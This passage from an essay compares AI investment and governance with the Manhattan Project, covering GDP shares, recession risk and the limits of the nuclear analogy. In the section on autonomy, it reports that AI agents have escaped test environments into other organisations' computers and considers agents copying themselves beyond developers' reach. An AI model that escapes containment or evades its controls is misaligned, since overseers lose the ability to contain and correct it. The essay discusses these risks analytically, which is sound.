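When Martin and Halina wrote, no AI project was "near Manhattan-like numbers". Spending has since grown enough that this objection no longer holds either. Both Ord and the Congressional Research Service estimate that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year, though Ord dates the peak to 1944 and the Service to 1946. Recent estimates for AI are all higher, but they count different things.

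*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, 2026) gives the narrowest estimate. It counts American spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend as AI spending, then adds data-centre construction and networking equipment. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the extra computers may be unrelated to AI.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total is too high as a measure of American AI investment because it includes warehouses, offices and data centres abroad. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) counts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells, whether or not it is for AI. That spending averaged 1.3 per cent of GDP between 2009 and 2024, so only the increase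 since then, about 1.2 per cent of GDP, could be due to the AI boom.

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects the United States to invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure over the eight years to 2032. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecoms booms.

| Spending | Share of US GDP | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
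| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | Government spending on the project |
| Juniewicz, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | AI data centres in the United States and their equipment |
| Wachter and Wachter, forecast for 2026 | 2.4% | All capital spending by five companies, worldwide |
| Klein, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% | Computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells in the United States, for any purpose |
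| Van Nieuwerburgh, yearly average for 2025 to 2032 | 3.6% | Projected AI data centres, chips and power equipment in the United States |

On the narrower measures, AI investment in 2026 takes two to three times the share of the economy that the bomb programme took at its peak, and it is likely to last longer. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the bomb programme from 1942 to 1946 at $2.2 billion, about 1 per cent of one year's GDP at the time. Eight years of AI investment at 3.63 per cent of GDP would total 29 per cent of one year's GDP, about 29 times as much. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a single one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly what the entire Manhattan Project would cost at today's prices.

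These figures measure economic weight rather than scientific effort. Most of the wartime money also went on plants. Those plants had one purpose, while the computers in an AI data centre may be used to train a new model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon.

### Would stopping wreck the economy?

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks this money is the difference between the two cases. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" fuel the work of those making today's dangerous technology, who are not ascetics "wrestling with their souls". He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. On this account, finance would make stopping costly even if China were no threat.

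The companies' accounts support him. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five largest spenders to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time is more than their operations bring in. They are covering the difference with leases, joint ventures and loans, often through separate companies whose debts do not appear on their own balance sheets. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees predicted such a shift to debt in *Financing the AI boom* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026). A company that stopped investing would still owe the money. Wachter and Wachter write that the big companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending.

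It is harder to say whether the whole economy depends on AI. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But he did not think growth would have been close to zero without the boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and he guessed that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what AI added.

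Later figures also suggest that the economy depends less completely on AI spending. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Business investment rose sharply, but consumer spending also grew, at a rate of 3.8 per cent. Many of the chips came from abroad, so part of the AI spending supported production in other countries. House building fell as data centres competed with it, and would presumably recover somewhat if data centre construction stopped.

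A stock market crash would do further damage. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, uses the standard estimate that people spend about two cents less for every dollar their shares lose. A $10 trillion fall would then reduce spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65 per cent of GDP. He considers this less frightening than 2008, partly because people cut their spending more when their homes lose value than when their shares do. Losing AI investment as well, which is 1.2 per cent of GDP in Klein's figures, would bring the total to just under 2 per cent. The loss would be smaller if the country imported fewer chips, and larger if lenders failed or people who lost their jobs spent less.

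That would be a serious recession, but governments have accepted recessions for lesser reasons than the risk of human extinction. Tooze's argument best explains what the companies and their investors want. They would bear the first losses and can lobby against any government that tries to impose them. Tooze (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, quotes a Wall Street Journal warning that an abrupt slowdown could send shock waves through the economy. If Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is right, a halt will become more expensive each year.

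But dependence on investors can end a boom as well as prolong it. The Manhattan Project could run for three years without revenue, while an AI company whose lenders lose confidence may have to stop building even if its rivals continue. This dependence therefore makes a deliberate halt harder but an unplanned one more likely. An unplanned halt would leave the existing chips, model weights and methods in place.

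### The missing proof

After August 1945 nobody doubted that atomic bombs could destroy a city. People still disagree about whether AI could cause a comparable disaster. Several studies that Hatz reviews treat this disagreement as an obstacle to international control. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope that governments will not need a similar catastrophe before they regulate AI.

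Hiroshima did less to bring the bomb under control than the argument suggests. Governments could agree on what the bomb could do and still disagree about how to control it. The Baruch Plan failed within a year, Stalin sped up his own programme, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took another 22 years. A frightening demonstration of a technology also shows governments what they might gain from it. AI has had no Hiroshima, which makes it harder to persuade governments to act but also leaves them less sure that superintelligence is possible and worth racing for.

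AI's harms might never be as obvious as a nuclear explosion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* argues that they look less like a nuclear attack than like nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and make harvests fail far from the war. Its examples include disinformation, polarisation and fake images, which gradually damage the systems that people depend on. It also warns that treating AI as a sudden all-or-nothing threat could repeat a way of thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

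The essay calls the systems of its day "artificial un-intelligence", a label that is now outdated, but its warning about slow damage has held up better. If the damage builds up gradually, no single event will end the argument the way Hiroshima did. People may also have more chances to correct course before the harm becomes permanent. But sudden harm is still possible, and a government that prepared only for gradual harm could be badly surprised by it.

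### A weapon does not act by itself

Klyman and Piliero list ten ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, including its falling cost and frequent open availability. Their list leaves out autonomous action, such as trying to escape containment, which a bomb cannot do even though it can explode by accident. Omitting this was reasonable in 2024 but would be strange now that agents have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

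Klyman and Piliero describe how the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, wants to find an equivalent for AI that even rivals would be glad to see each other use. A lock on a warhead has to stop thieves and disobedient soldiers, but a lock on an AI agent may also have to stop the agent itself, which might be better at finding flaws in software than the people who wrote the lock.

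Autonomy weakens the argument that a country must build superintelligence before its enemy does. The first country to build a bomb could count on it to do nothing until somebody used it. A country that built a superintelligence it could not control would not have gained a weapon, and its enemy would be no safer. Autonomy also gives more reason to worry that AI cannot be undone, if later agents become able to copy themselves beyond their developers' reach.

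### Does a loose comparison still help?

Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the comparison. The 43 studies in her review use nuclear history in three ways that do not require AI to be much like a bomb.

One use of the comparison is to borrow concepts. A group led by Stafford, for example, combined the logic of an arms race, in which each side's search for security frightens the other, with that of a patent race. They found that investment in safety can increase risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Another use is to learn what to avoid. The Baruch Plan suggests that a country will reject an agreement that seems to lock in its rival's lead. The third is to widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, would have countries regulate frontier AI at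 home, share its benefits and keep essential supplies from countries that refuse to join.

These uses of the comparison need more similarity than Hatz allows. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if today's rivals would be as suspicious of each other as Truman's and Stalin's governments were. If an AI agency would fail for reasons unrelated to uranium, the evidence for that has to come from facts about AI. Nuclear history is useful for suggesting where to look, but it isn't evidence. Governments once discussed an idea as bold as international ownership of uranium mines, but that doesn't show that a similar idea would work for chips.

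The comparison is also flexible enough to support almost any conclusion. Within about ten weeks in late 2026, four writers drew different lessons from the same history. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, used it to argue that people can control dangerous technology. Tallarita concluded that someone will very probably build superintelligence if it is possible. Common Dreams stressed the power and responsibility of scientists. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, called for an effort on AI's risks on the scale of the Manhattan Project. These lessons do not strictly contradict one another, since people might build a dangerous technology and then control it. But each writer relied on a different part of the history, and the history gives no reason to prefer one part to another.

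The comparison is useful when the writer specifies which feature of the two cases matters and what evidence would count against the claim. Ord's estimate that an AI company's key ideas would leak within two months to two years meets this standard. It rests on a known cause, sympathisers with legitimate access, and anyone can ask whether AI companies employ such people and how quickly their methods have spread. Calling a programme a "Manhattan Project" because it is large and urgent makes no testable prediction.

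The comparison rests on a single case. Tallarita calls the bomb perhaps the only precedent for people building something that they think might destroy civilisation. Suppose we initially considered every probability from 0 to 100 per cent equally plausible for governments building a catastrophic weapon once they can. After seeing them do it once, we could say with 90 per cent confidence only that the probability lies between about 22 and 97 per cent (the square roots of 0.05 and 0.95). Ten independent cases with the same result would narrow the range to between about 76 and 99.5 per cent. But the national nuclear programmes were not independent, because they all started from the same discovery and the later ones knew that a bomb worked.

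Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the historical record may also be biased. A nuclear war between the superpowers might have killed the historians who now study deterrence, so their survival is weak evidence of how safe the Cold War was.

One case can still disprove a claim that something never happens. Rutherford's contemporaries built a bomb from a reaction that leading physicists had failed to foresee, and South Africa dismantled weapons it had built itself. But neither case shows how often such things happen, which is what people who invoke the bomb in arguments about AI usually want to know.
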